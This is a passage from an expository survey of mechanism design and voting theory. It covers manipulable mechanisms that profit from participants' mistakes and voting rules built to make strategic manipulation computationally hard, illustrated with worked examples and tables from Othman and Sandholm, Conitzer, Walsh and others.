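When participants are interchangeable, the designer can get the windfall with a mechanism that gives nobody a reason to lie. If there are only two types and everybody is of type *a*, the windfall condition requires that they be better off when all report *a* than when all report *a′*, although each gains individually by reporting *a′*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody's best individual choice leads to a worse result for all. Let *o* be the outcome when all report *a*, and *o′* the outcome when all report *a′*. If type *a′* also prefers *o*, the designer can always choose *o*. Otherwise the designer can choose *o* if all report *a*, and *o′* if anybody reports *a′*. Nobody then gains by lying, because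 a participant of type *a* who claims to be *a′* can only change *o* to *o′*. Either mechanism does better than always choosing *o′*, so the manipulable mechanism fails the no-loss condition. This solution doesn't work in the game between row and column, because column gets nothing from *o*₄ and would rather force *o*₁.

Affine welfare makes interchangeable participants possible again, because the designer can value outcomes that the participants dislike. The payoffs Othman and Sandholm print for this case contain an error. With one participant of each type, a participant who fails to lie lowers the designer's total from 6 to 5. Swapping the 1 and the 3 in the payoffs for type *a′* when the reports differ repairs the example, so the total rises from 6 to 7 instead.

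### Ties, honest failures and other aims

The impossibility result depends on the strict inequality in the windfall condition. If mistakes only have to leave the designer no worse off, the same addition shows that the designer must be indifferent between *A* and *B*. If the designer also gives the participant's utility any weight, both types must be indifferent between them too, which largely rules out distinct manipulable types. Othman and Sandholm defend the strict version by arguing that a designer who hopes to gain from mistakes should not be indifferent to what people report.

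The weaker condition leaves much more room for manipulable mechanisms to have an advantage when a seller cares only about revenue. Suppose a shop sells red and blue coats for $100 but charges $80, the most students will pay, to anyone who claims to be a student. Other customers would pay $120 for their favourite colour. Those who prefer red and those who prefer blue are distinct manipulable types, because their best lies lead to different coats. These lies bring in $80 each, and any mistake brings in $80 or $100, as long as the customer still buys a coat. The shop never earns less than if it charged everybody $80, and it earns more whenever a customer doesn't think to lie.

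Li and Dworczak (2024) argue in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* that improvements of this weaker kind are common. In one of their examples, an auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder remains, but also lets bidders jump ahead by naming a higher price. Jumping is never better than waiting, and bidders who think through what their rivals might do will not jump. But some bidders may miss this, because a jump can still win the item at a profit while waiting may win nothing. Revenue is the same if nobody jumps and higher on average if somebody does.

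The result also depends on participants making arbitrary mistakes. If a participant who finds no manipulation tells the truth, type *a* never submits type *b*'s lie, and the contradiction disappears in most cases. It remains only if the best lies form a loop. For example, if type *a*'s best lie is to claim to be *b*, and type *b*'s is to claim to be *a*, then *R* would have to be both higher and lower after a report of *a* than after a report of *b*. Without such loops, every type but one can be manipulable. The first-price auction has no loops, since a bidder's best lie is always to claim a lower value. The seller gains whenever a bidder who would have shaded is honest instead.

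An example, which is not Othman and Sandholm's, shows how much this assumption matters. A manager can move to a north office, move to a south office or stay put. A colleague gains 2 only if the manager stays. The manager either needs one of the new offices, which is then worth 4, or slightly prefers it, which makes it worth 1. The manager's other two options are worth nothing, and all four types are equally likely. The manipulable mechanism gives managers the office they say they need and leaves managers who report only a slight preference where they are. Managers with a slight preference therefore gain by claiming a need.

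| Manager's type | Best truthful mechanism | Manipulable, best lie | Manipulable, truth | Manipulable, wrong office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs north | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Needs south | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slightly prefers north | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers south | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average welfare | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |

The mechanism has two manipulable types. When managers fail to find their best lie, it does better than the best truthful mechanism if they report honestly instead, and worse if they claim to need the wrong office.

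Some researchers do assume that people tell the truth by default. According to *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024), Troyan and Morrill assume in their theory of "non-obvious manipulability" that participants are honest unless a lie is obviously better. A lie is obviously better if its best possible result beats honesty's best, or if its worst possible result beats honesty's worst. Troyan and Morrill based this on evidence from school admissions that people often fail to recognize when lying would benefit them. Such evidence makes it plausible that people will tell the truth even when a lie would serve them better, but this is not enough for the designer, because a few people who lie badly can cancel the gain from many who are honest.

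Finally, the proof assumes that a participant's type matters to the designer only through that participant's utility. Suppose a college offers two courses and wants each student to take the more suitable one, but some students prefer the other. If the college asks about aptitude and assigns courses accordingly, these students gain by lying. If they all lie successfully, everybody gets the course they want, just as if the college had let them choose. Any student who fails to lie successfully ends up in the more suitable course, so the college gains from every mistake. This is true even though there are two manipulable types, students who want the first course but are suited to the second and students in the opposite position. The proof does not apply here because the college's preference between the two courses depends on the student's aptitude.

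### The comparison in elections

Othman and Sandholm consider their results less discouraging for voting. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-trivial voting rule for three or more candidates is manipulable, so there is no non-trivial truthful rule that a manipulable one could do worse than. This argument applies to truthfulness in dominant strategies, but given voters' beliefs about one another, the revelation principle still provides a Bayes-Nash truthful counterpart to a manipulable rule.

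Li and Dworczak show that a designer can be sure of doing better than dictatorship, a trivial truthful rule in which one voter decides. In their example, two voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c*. Each voter gets 1 from their first choice, ½ from their second and 0 from their third, and all rankings are equally likely. The designer cares about whichever voter is worse off and dislikes risk. Dictatorship is the best mechanism in which both voters can always recognize their best strategy. In an earlier draft, Li and Dworczak (2021) state this both for ordinary strategyproof mechanisms and for voters who can recognize a strategy as best only if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of any alternative.

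Their alternative lets the first voter choose one of three menus, {*a*}, {*b*} or {*a*, *c*}, and the second voter then picks from that menu. The first voter's choice is obvious under five of the six rankings. The exception is a voter who ranks *c* first, *b* second and *a* third, because {*a*, *c*} may lead to their best or worst option, while {*b*} guarantees the middle one. The designer does better than under dictatorship whichever of these two menus that voter chooses. If the designer values an outcome at 0, 0.7 or 1 when the worse-off voter gets 0, ½ or 1 respectively, dictatorship scores 0.567 on average. The menus score 0.586 if the undecided voter takes {*a*, *c*} and 0.589 if they take {*b*}.

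Li and Dworczak assume that voters avoid strategies they can see are worse, so their result, unlike the windfall condition, does not cover arbitrary mistakes. It also doesn't depend on computational limits, since a perfectly rational voter would choose one of the same two menus and the designer would still gain. The gain comes from dropping the requirement that every voter have a dominant strategy. For selling a single item, however, Li and Dworczak find that under standard assumptions about bidders' values, no confusing mechanism is guaranteed to raise more revenue than the best simple one.

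### When the gamble pays

A designer whose mechanism isn't manipulation-optimal may lose if participants lie successfully, and so has to estimate how often they will. The following rule is not from Othman and Sandholm but follows from comparing averages. Let *T* be welfare under the best truthful mechanism, *H* welfare under the manipulable one when manipulation fails, and *M* welfare when it succeeds, with *H* above *T* and *T* above *M*. If manipulation succeeds with probability *s*, the manipulable mechanism is better when

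(1 − *s*)*H* + *sM* > *T*,

which means that

*s* < (*H* − *T*)/(*H* − *M*).

With *T* = 10, *H* = 12 and *M* = 7, the limit is 40%. For the committee whose chair is indifferent with probability 0.7, *T* is 2.6, *H* is 2.8 and *M* is 2.1. The designer should therefore use the manipulable mechanism only if an indifferent chair finds the lie less than about 29% of the time. If *M* equals *T* and *H* is still above *T*, the limit is 100% and the designer never does worse with the manipulable mechanism.

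*H* has to be an average over everything that participants do when they fail to find their best lie. In the office example, *H* is 3 if these participants are all honest. If half of them claim to need the wrong office, it falls to 2.5, which is no better than the truthful mechanism.

The probability that a manipulation succeeds can also change while the rules stay the same, for example because people tell each other about lies that worked. Suppose that in the case with a 40% limit, 10% of manipulations succeed in the first year and the share rises by ten percentage points each year. The designer gains 1.5 units in the first year, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third, breaks even in the fourth and loses from then on. By the end of the seventh year, the losses have cancelled the 3 units gained in the first three years.

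## Voting rules designed to make manipulation hard to compute

Because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out an attractive truthful rule for most elections, researchers have tried to make profitable lies hard to find instead. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed looking for rules under which votes are easy to count but a successful manipulation is NP-hard to find. The paper compares this to cryptography, where a message should be easy to encrypt but the code difficult to break.

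Some complicated rules are unsuitable because they may also make it hard for the people counting the votes to determine the winner. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a rule under which it is NP-hard to tell whether a given candidate has won. Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice* jokes that a winner's term might expire before anyone could establish the victory.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give several reasons to discourage manipulation. A popular candidate may lose because everybody expects them to, and the result then hides their popularity. Voters also waste effort on strategy, and well-informed voters gain influence at the expense of others. Making manipulations hard to compute could worsen this inequality, because the voters with the most skill or computing power would still find some.

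### An easy case

Under the Borda count, voters rank all the candidates. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0, and the candidate with the most points wins. Suppose two voters rank the candidates *b*, *a*, *c*, one voter ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, and ties go to *b*. A fourth voter prefers *a*, then *b*, then *c*.

| Candidate | Points from the other three voters | Total if the fourth votes *a*, *b*, *c* | Total if the fourth votes *a*, *c*, *b* |
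|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| *b* | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A sincere vote produces a tie at 6, which *b* wins. If the fourth voter ranks *b* last, *a* wins by 6 to 5.

Bartholdi and colleagues describe a greedy algorithm that finds such votes, assuming the voter knows how everybody else voted. The voter puts their favourite first, then looks for another candidate who could take second place without stopping the favourite from winning. If there is one, the voter puts that candidate second and fills the remaining places the same way. If no candidate fits, the voter gives up. In the example, *b* can't take second place because it would then have 6 points and win the tie, but *c* can, which leaves *b* last. With ten candidates, the voter needs at most 45 checks, although there are about 3.6 million possible rankings.

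The algorithm never gets stuck when a winning vote exists. Suppose it gets stuck even though some other vote would have elected the favourite. Let *u* be the candidate that this other vote ranks highest among those the algorithm had not yet placed. The other vote ranks *u* above all the other unplaced candidates, just as the algorithm would have done by putting *u* in the next free place. So *u* scores at least as much in the other vote as it would have from that place, and the favourite scores no more than it does from first place. But the algorithm got stuck because *u* would have beaten the favourite from the next free place, so *u* also beats the favourite under the other vote, which contradicts the assumption.

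This argument works for any rule that elects the candidate with the highest score, provided that a candidate's score never falls when a voter changes their ranking but still places that candidate above everyone it was above before. Plurality, Borda, Copeland's rule and maximin all meet this condition. Copeland's rule counts a candidate's wins minus its losses in head-to-head contests, and maximin counts a candidate's supporters in its worst head-to-head contest. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that the algorithm also works for more complicated formulas, such as a third of the Borda count plus a fifth of the Copeland score plus two sevenths of the maximin score.

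### Rules that defeat the greedy algorithm

Chess federations have used a version of Copeland's rule that breaks ties in favor of the player whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Bartholdi and colleagues call this second-order Copeland and prove that it is NP-hard to manipulate. The greedy algorithm fails because the order in which a voter ranks the lower candidates can change who wins the contests among them, and therefore how much a victory over each counts in the tie-break. A voter who helps one candidate may unintentionally help a rival who has beaten that candidate.

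Their proof relies on satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. The task is to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds, with conditions such as "*X* is true or *Y* is false or *Z* is true". Bartholdi and colleagues show how to turn any such list into an election in which finding a winning vote also solves the satisfiability problem. This conversion, called a reduction, means that a fast method for manipulating every election would also solve every satisfiability problem.

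In their election, two candidates represent each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". The two are tied head to head, so the manipulator's vote decides between them. Each condition also has a candidate, who has the same Copeland score as the manipulator's favourite but is 3 points behind on the tie-break. This candidate has beaten the three variable candidates in its condition and gains a tie-break point for each of them that wins its tied contest. Each variable takes the value whose candidate loses, and a condition holds when at least one of its three variable candidates loses. Its condition candidate then gains at most 2 points and stays behind the favourite. The favourite is therefore the sole winner exactly when all the conditions hold.

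Some public elections use the single transferable vote (STV), called instant runoff when there is a single winner. In each round, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and each ballot for that candidate passes to the next remaining candidate on it. Under STV, ranking one's favourite first can be a mistake. Suppose *a* has 5 first places, *b* has 4 and *c* has 4. If *b* drops out, its votes go to *a*, and if *c* drops out, its votes go to *b*. In a tie for last place, *c* drops out. One more voter wants *a* to win. If this voter ranks *a* first, *c* drops out and *b* beats *a* by 8 to 6. If the voter ranks *c* first, *b* drops out and *a* beats *c* by 9 to 5. The greedy algorithm would not find this vote because it always starts by putting *a* first.

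Under single transferable vote (STV) with many candidates, a single ballot can affect a long series of eliminations, each of which changes the later ones. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved that STV is NP-hard to manipulate, even for one voter. Unlike the chess tie-break, STV was already used in political elections, so the result suggested that a practical rule could also resist manipulation.

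### Adding a preround

Conitzer and Sandholm later proposed making existing rules harder to manipulate by adding a preround, in which candidates are paired and the loser of each head-to-head contest drops out. The original rule then picks a winner from the remaining candidates, using the same ballots. According to Conitzer, it is easier to persuade people to modify a rule they already use than to adopt a new one. The preround also preserves some good properties of the original rule. For example, if the original rule elects a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head whenever there is one, the modified rule does too.

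Plurality is the simplest rule to manipulate, since a voter who wants to elect somebody only has to vote for them. Adding a preround whose schedule everybody knows in advance makes manipulation NP-hard. Conitzer proves this by reduction from satisfiability. Two short conditions, "*X* or *Y*" and "not *X* or *Y*", are enough to show how the reduction works.

The election has ten candidates: the manipulator's favourite, *p*; one candidate for each of the two conditions; four variable candidates, "*X* true", "*X* false", "*Y* true" and "*Y* false"; and three dummies, whom every voter except the manipulator ranks at the bottom. In the preround, "*X* true" meets "*X* false" and "*Y* true" meets "*Y* false". The favourite and the two condition candidates each meet a dummy and win.

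There are 34 voters besides the manipulator. Ten rank *p* first. For each condition, eight voters rank that condition's candidate first, and four put the two variable candidates that would satisfy the condition at the top, followed by the condition's candidate. The voters' other preferences leave each pair of variable candidates tied 17 to 17, so the manipulator's ballot can decide both contests in any combination.

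| Variable candidates left after the preround | Votes for *p* | Votes for "*X* or *Y*" | Votes for "not *X* or *Y*" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* true, *Y* true | 10 | 8 | 8 | *p* |
| *X* true, *Y* false | 10 | 8 | 12 | "not *X* or *Y*" |
| *X* false, *Y* true | 10 | 8 | 8 | *p* |
| *X* false, *Y* false | 10 | 12 | 8 | "*X* or *Y*" |

If both variable candidates that would satisfy a condition are eliminated, four extra votes pass to that condition's candidate, who then beats *p*. If at least one survives, those four votes stay with a variable candidate, and no variable candidate gets more than 8 votes. The table excludes the manipulator's vote, which can't make up a difference of two.

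In this small case, the manipulator only has to rank "*Y* true" above "*Y* false". But the same construction works for any list of conditions, and with 50 variables the manipulator can break the ties in more than a million billion ways. Conitzer gives similar constructions for Borda, maximin and STV.

### Drawing the schedule later

Manipulation becomes harder still, at least formally, if officials draw the schedule at random after everyone has voted. The manipulator must then work out whether any ballot gives the favourite at least a certain chance of winning. Conitzer proves that this problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem such as satisfiability, instead of finding just one.

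The proof uses elections in which half of the other candidates are strong rivals whom the favourite cannot beat. The favourite wins only if it has no opponent in the preround and each strong rival loses to one of the remaining candidates. To find the favourite's chances, the manipulator must count the schedules in which this happens. With 21 candidates there are already about 13.7 billion schedules.

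However, the manipulator's ballot does not affect the favourite's chances in these elections, so the proof shows that calculating the exact odds is hard, not that finding a better ballot is hard. A voter who needed only a rough figure could also simulate 10,000 random schedules, which would usually give the odds to within a percentage point.

In Conitzer's most elaborate version, officials draw part of the schedule, ask voters about some of the pairs, draw more of it, and so on. The manipulator has to plan a response to every possible draw. This is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. All voters answer the same questions at the same time, and the questions never depend on earlier answers, so nobody can learn from the questions how others have voted. But voters have to answer several times,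 and Elkind and Lipmaa, in *Hybrid Voting Protocols and Hardness of Manipulation*, prefer single-ballot rules because it is difficult to get citizens to vote more than once.

### What a preround can cost

Elkind and Lipmaa also object that a preround can elect a candidate even though every voter prefers somebody else. The following example, which is not theirs, has seven voters and uses plurality after the preround.

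| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | *f*, *d*, *a*, *b*, *e*, *g* |
| 2 | *d*, *a*, *b*, *f*, *e*, *g* |
| 3 | *a*, *b*, *d*, *f*, *e*, *g* |

Suppose *a* meets *d*, *b* meets *e*, and *f* meets *g*. Then *d* beats *a* by 4 to 3, and *b* and *f* win easily. Among the survivors, *b* wins with 3 votes against 2 each for *d* and *f*, although all seven voters prefer *a* to *b*. If *a* had met *e* and *b* had met *d*, *a* would have won instead, so anyone who can choose the schedule can decide this election without voting.

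Elkind and Lipmaa instead generalize the preround. Their hybrid rules use a few steps of one voting rule to eliminate some candidates and then apply another rule to the rest. Many hybrids are NP-hard to manipulate even if both component rules are easy to manipulate. For example, Borda is easy for a single voter to manipulate, but it becomes hard if the rule first eliminates the candidates with the lowest Borda scores and then recalculates the scores of the others. Similarly, STV amounts to repeated plurality with one candidate eliminated each time. Some hybrids also avoid electing a candidate when every voter prefers a particular other candidate. But a hybrid that begins with plurality is almost as easy to manipulate as its second rule.

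### One-way functions

In *Small Coalitions Cannot Manipulate Voting*, Elkind and Lipmaa (2005) set out to remove officials' influence over the schedule. They use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. For instance, if such a function computes the schedule from the ballots, officials can't choose it, and a manipulator can't simply work backwards from a desired schedule to a ballot that produces it. Elkind and Lipmaa also extend the hardness results from one manipulator to a large fraction of the voters.

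One-way functions seem promising because they are hard to reverse for typical inputs, not only in the worst case. But a manipulator may not need to reverse the function. With ten candidates, there are only 945 possible schedules. A manipulator who knew all the other ballots could keep reordering the candidates near the bottom of their own ballot and recomputing the schedule until they got the one they wanted, which would take about 945 attempts on average. Elkind and Lipmaa also show that their approach cannot achieve certain very desirable kinds of hardness.

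### Few candidates, many manipulators

The hardness results for a single voter all assume that the number of candidates can grow without limit. With five candidates there are only 120 possible ballots, and a voter who knows the other votes can try every one. For STV, Conitzer describes a faster method that can handle many more candidates. It simulates the count and, whenever the manipulator's vote could save the candidate about to drop out, follows both possibilities. A vote that saves a candidate stays with that candidate until they drop out, so the manipulator has no further choice until then, which limits the number of cases. The running time grows in proportion to the number of voters times 1.62 to the power of the number of candidates. That factor is about 123 for ten candidates and about 1.9 million for thirty, which is still manageable for a computer.

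Coalitions can make the problem harder, because their members must coordinate their votes. Under Borda, for example, the greedy algorithm works for one manipulator, but Conitzer and Walsh report that the problem is NP-hard for two. This hardness too requires many candidates. With only three candidates and equally weighted votes, a coalition of ten has just 3,003 combinations of ballots to try, since it doesn't matter which member casts which ballot.

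When votes have different weights, as they do at a shareholders' meeting, coalitions can face an NP-hard problem with only three candidates. Under the veto rule, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the least weight against them wins. Suppose a coalition wants to elect *a*, who already has 29 units of weight against them, while *b* and *c* have none. The coalition's members have weights of 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8, for a total of 60. To elect *a*, they must put at least 30 units against each of *b* and *c*, so they must split their weight exactly in half.

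If they assign the largest weights first and always add the next one to the lighter side, the totals are 34 and 26, and *a* loses. The only split that works puts 16 and 14 against one rival and 12, 10 and 8 against the other. Dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. But as Conitzer and Walsh note, a standard method solves it quickly when the numbers are small. A coalition of 50 shareholders would therefore struggle only if their weights had many digits.

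Conitzer works out how many candidates each rule needs before manipulation by a weighted coalition becomes NP-hard. The number is three for veto, Borda and STV, four for Copeland and maximin, and seven for a knockout tournament with a random draw. Manipulation stays easy for any number of candidates under plurality and a knockout tournament with a known draw. Small details can change these figures. For example, Conitzer and Walsh note that under Copeland's rule with three candidates, electing a sole winner is NP-hard if a head-to-head tie is worth 0 points and easy if it is worth any other score.

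These figures are for coalitions that want to elect a particular candidate. A coalition that only wants to stop a candidate from winning has an easier task under veto, Borda, Copeland and maximin, where a fast method exists for any number of candidates. Under STV, the task remains NP-hard.

### Knowing how others will vote

All of these results assume that the manipulators know exactly how everyone else has voted. Bartholdi and colleagues defend this assumption as cautious, because a rule that resists fully informed manipulators should also resist those who know less. Full knowledge is a special case of partial knowledge, so a method that could handle every kind of uncertainty would also have to solve the hard cases where there is no uncertainty. Uncertainty can even make manipulation hard under a rule that is otherwise easy to manipulate. Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some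 Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, shows that manipulation becomes intractable under many common rules when the manipulator has incomplete information about the votes.

But real voters can gain by lying without solving the problem exactly. In the Borda example, the fourth voter only needs to know that *b* is the main rival and that *c* has little support. Ranking *b* last is then a good bet, even if the voter can't tell whether it will change the result.

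Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only the worst case, and that a rule of thumb might find most manipulations in real elections, as later experiments suggest. They reply that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it proves that some elections are manipulable without showing how many. This reply does not help a designer much. If few elections are manipulable, there is little need for a rule that makes manipulation hard. If many are, the rule protects voters only when manipulation is hard to compute in those elections.

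## Whether hard-to-manipulate voting rules resist manipulation in practice

Since the mid-2000s, researchers have looked for voting rules that are hard to manipulate in most elections where voters could gain by manipulating, not just in the worst case. Most of their results suggest that no reasonable rule meets this standard.

### Elections with two possible winners

Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that a rule cannot usually be hard to manipulate if most manipulable elections under it have two properties:

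- Weak monotonicity: if the manipulators can make *x* win at all, then *y* does not win when they all rank *x* first and *y* last.
- Two possible winners: the manipulators can make either of exactly two candidates win.

The proof is a short search that works for any voting rule. The manipulators, who know how everybody else voted, choose any ballots for themselves and compute the winner, *y*. They then take each of the other candidates in turn, rank that candidate first and *y* last on all their ballots, and count again, stopping when somebody other than *y* wins. With ten candidates, this takes at most ten counts.

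If the election has both properties, the search always finds the second possible winner, *x*. When the manipulators rank *x* first and *y* last, weak monotonicity rules out *y*, which leaves only *x*. If a candidate other than *y* wins earlier in the search, that candidate must also be *x*.

In the Borda election described earlier, the fourth voter's sincere ballot elects *b*. The search then tries a ballot with *a* first and *b* last, which elects *a*. The search also succeeds in the STV election where ranking *a* first backfires, although weak monotonicity fails there. A ballot with *a* first and *b* last still elects *b*, but the next ballot tried, with *c* first and *b* last, elects *a*.

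If 90% of manipulable elections have both properties, the search succeeds in at least 90% of them. It has no such guarantee when three candidates could win. A coalition with weighted votes may then have to divide its votes between rivals, which is NP-hard under Borda and veto.

Conitzer argues that a sensible rule should have both properties. Without weak monotonicity, ranking a candidate higher would no longer mean supporting them. As an electorate grows, the gaps between candidates' scores also tend to grow, so a few votes may decide between the two leaders but will rarely decide among three.

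Simulations support this argument. Conitzer drew 1,000 manipulable elections at a time, with voters who tended to agree with a "correct" ranking but often made mistakes. As the number of voters grew, the share of elections with both properties approached 100% under every rule tested with three candidates and one manipulator. When votes were completely random, the share still rose above 70%. With five candidates, only STV fell short, perhaps because the test for STV was very conservative.

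A designer can avoid the theorem, but only by accepting other drawbacks. One rule picks two candidates at random and elects the one that a majority prefers. Voters then have no reason to lie, but with ten candidates, one who would beat every rival head to head wins only one time in five. Another rule ignores every ballot that doesn't include the solution to a hard factoring problem, which makes honest voting as hard as manipulation. The theorem also doesn't cover rules whose winner is hard to compute, such as Dodgson's, because the search for a manipulation has to compute the winner. But manipulators could use any counting method that is fast enough for officials.

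### Distributions that favour hard elections

Claims about most elections depend on how likely each election is assumed to be. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, tried to reduce this dependence with junta distributions, which concentrate on hard elections. They hoped that a method that usually works on these would also usually work on ordinary ones. For rules that award points by position, such as Borda and veto, they proved that a greedy procedure usually finds a manipulation for a coalition of weighted voters when the number of candidates is fixed. Its chance of failure shrinks as the number of voters grows.

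A junta distribution must meet three basic conditions. The manipulation problem must remain NP-hard when restricted to elections that the distribution can produce. The probability that manipulation is possible must stay away from 0 and 1 as elections grow. Any election that can arise must have a probability above a certain minimum. Procaccia and Rosenschein add two conditions specific to voting.

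Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, show that the three basic conditions are too weak by themselves. Their example is satisfiability, where it is easy to pick, for any given length, one logical formula that is obviously satisfiable and one that obviously isn't. A distribution can give almost half its weight to each of these two and spread the rest over all the others. This distribution meets the three conditions, but a program that recognizes only the two easy formulas is almost always right. By the junta argument, satisfiability would then be easy under almost any natural distribution, which few computer scientists believe.

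This doesn't refute the voting theorem, which relies on the two additional conditions. But nobody had proved that success on a junta distribution carries over to ordinary elections, and the example shows that a proof would need more than the basic conditions.

Erdélyi and colleagues also object to the term "average-case complexity", which normally refers to running time. Suppose a method takes one second in 999 elections out of a thousand and a billion seconds in the remaining one. It is almost always fast, but its average running time is about a million seconds, or more than 11 days. A more extreme example is a problem whose only difficult inputs are strings of zeros, which encode questions that no program can answer in general. Each length has only one such string, so a program can be right about almost all inputs even though the problem is unsolvable. *On Approximating Optimal Weighted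 Lobbying*, an earlier version of the paper, exempts Conitzer and Sandholm from this criticism because they claim only that their search often succeeds.

Running time matters less to an election designer than to a complexity theorist. A voter trying to manipulate a single election can give up after a minute, so the designer needs to know how often a voter can find a successful manipulation in that time.

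The dependence on a particular distribution is a more serious problem. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, count it among the "debilitating limitations" of results about frequency, along with unproven assumptions. They recommend still studying the worst case, since a rule that is easy to manipulate even in the worst case can't be hard in typical ones. But the designer has a problem too, because, as Conitzer points out, whoever runs an election usually can't control how voters' preferences are distributed, and so can't arrange for the hard cases to come up.

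### How often a random lie succeeds

Other researchers have asked how often a voter gains by lying at random, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves open. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) assume that voters choose their rankings independently and that all rankings are equally likely. They then replace a randomly chosen voter's ballot with a random one.

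The results depend on how far a rule is from trivial ones such as dictatorship. This distance, *ε*, is the share of possible elections whose outcome would have to change to make the rule trivial. There are *n* voters and *m* candidates, *C* and *C′* are constants, and a neutral rule treats all candidates alike.

| Result | Candidates | Rules covered | Chance of success is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
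| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | All | *Cε*⁶/*n* |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | Neutral | *C′ε*²/*n* |
| Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel | 4 or more | Neutral | *ε*²/(10⁹*n*⁴*m*³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | All | *ε*¹⁵/(10⁴¹*n*⁶⁸*m*¹⁶⁷) |

Friedgut and colleagues derive their result from Arrow's theorem. Arrow considered rules for combining voters' rankings in which society's preference between two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. Apart from dictatorships and similarly trivial rules, every such rule sometimes produces a cycle, in which society prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

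If random lies almost never succeed under a voting rule, then voters' opinions of candidate *c* have little effect on whether *a* or *b* wins. Friedgut and colleagues use this to turn the voting rule into a way of combining rankings that meets Arrow's condition and rarely produces cycles. By a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem, this way of combining rankings must be close to one of the trivial cases, and so must the voting rule.

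With three candidates, this has no bearing on computational difficulty, since a voter can try all six ballots. The later results are relevant because they concern a simple kind of lie, in which a voter reorders four neighbouring candidates on the ballot. With ten candidates, a voter who knows the other votes can test every such lie with at most 168 ballots instead of millions.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel cover only neutral rules, which leaves out many rules in actual use. If two voters disagree about two candidates, any fixed way to break the tie must favour one of the voters or one of the candidates. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the restriction to neutral rules. They also mention local elections in Philadelphia in which three people stayed on the ballot although they could not or would not take office.

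The guaranteed chances are tiny. With 100 voters, ten candidates and an *ε* of 0.1, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel's formula gives 1 in 10⁵³, and Mossel and Rácz's gives 1 in 10³⁵⁹. The true chances may be far higher, since Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best possible figures. They prove that the chance of success does not shrink exponentially as elections grow. Computer scientists call such a chance "non-negligible", but the proof gives little information about an election of ordinary size.

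The theorems also don't prove that most manipulable elections are easy to manipulate. Suppose voters could gain by lying in 10% of elections but could easily find the right lie in only a thousandth of those. The success rate would be 1 in 10,000, well above the guaranteed minimum, but manipulation would still be hard in 99.9% of the elections where lying could help. Friedgut and colleagues add that real votes are not uniformly random and that only a few voters may be able to manipulate efficiently.

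### How large a coalition needs to be

A single voter seldom affects a large election under any rule. For coalitions, Procaccia and Rosenschein found that the critical size under most rules that award points by position is around the square root of the number of other voters, or about 100 in an electorate of 10,000. In a large electorate, much smaller coalitions almost never change the result, and much larger ones almost always can.

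*How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) extends this to almost all common rules, and to bribery and the adding or deleting of votes. If the number of candidates is fixed and voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, then almost always either the number of votes a manipulator needs is zero, on the order of √*n* or on the order of *n*, or no number is enough. A manipulator can therefore learn something about the size of the task without any computation. But the result concerns very large electorates, and Xia doesn't know how large they must be.

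Hard elections might still be common near the critical size. In satisfiability, short lists of conditions are usually easy to satisfy and long ones are usually impossible to satisfy. The hard cases cluster around a sharp boundary between the two, called a phase transition. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, looked for a similar boundary in veto elections with three candidates and weighted votes.

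Walsh found that a coalition's chance of success rises smoothly with its size, and that manipulation is usually easy even at the critical size. By the time a coalition is large enough to affect the result, the other votes have usually left big gaps between the candidates' totals, which makes it easy either to find a split of the coalition's votes that works or to show that none exists.

The problem became hard when the other votes were highly correlated and the election was "hung", but a single uncorrelated voter was enough to make it easy again. The earlier veto example, in which a coalition must divide 60 units of weight exactly in half, shows how this can happen. Suppose another voter puts 10 units against *b*. The simple method that failed before divides the coalition's weight into 34 and 26. If the coalition now puts 34 against *c* and 26 against *b*, then *c* has 34 units against it,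 *b* has 36, and *a* wins with 29.

### Searching for manipulations under STV

STV is a more demanding test because manipulating it can be NP-hard even for a single voter when votes are unweighted. Walsh (2010) argues in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* for running experiments as well as proving theorems, because theorems often assume uniformly random votes, can hide large constants, and may hold only for electorates larger than any real one.

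Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, generated 1,000 elections for each combination of voter and candidate numbers, with up to 128 of each. One additional voter, who knew all the other votes, tried to elect a candidate chosen at random. Walsh's program improves on the branching search that Conitzer describes for STV by stopping as soon as it finds a ballot that elects the chosen candidate and abandoning any branch in which that candidate is eliminated.

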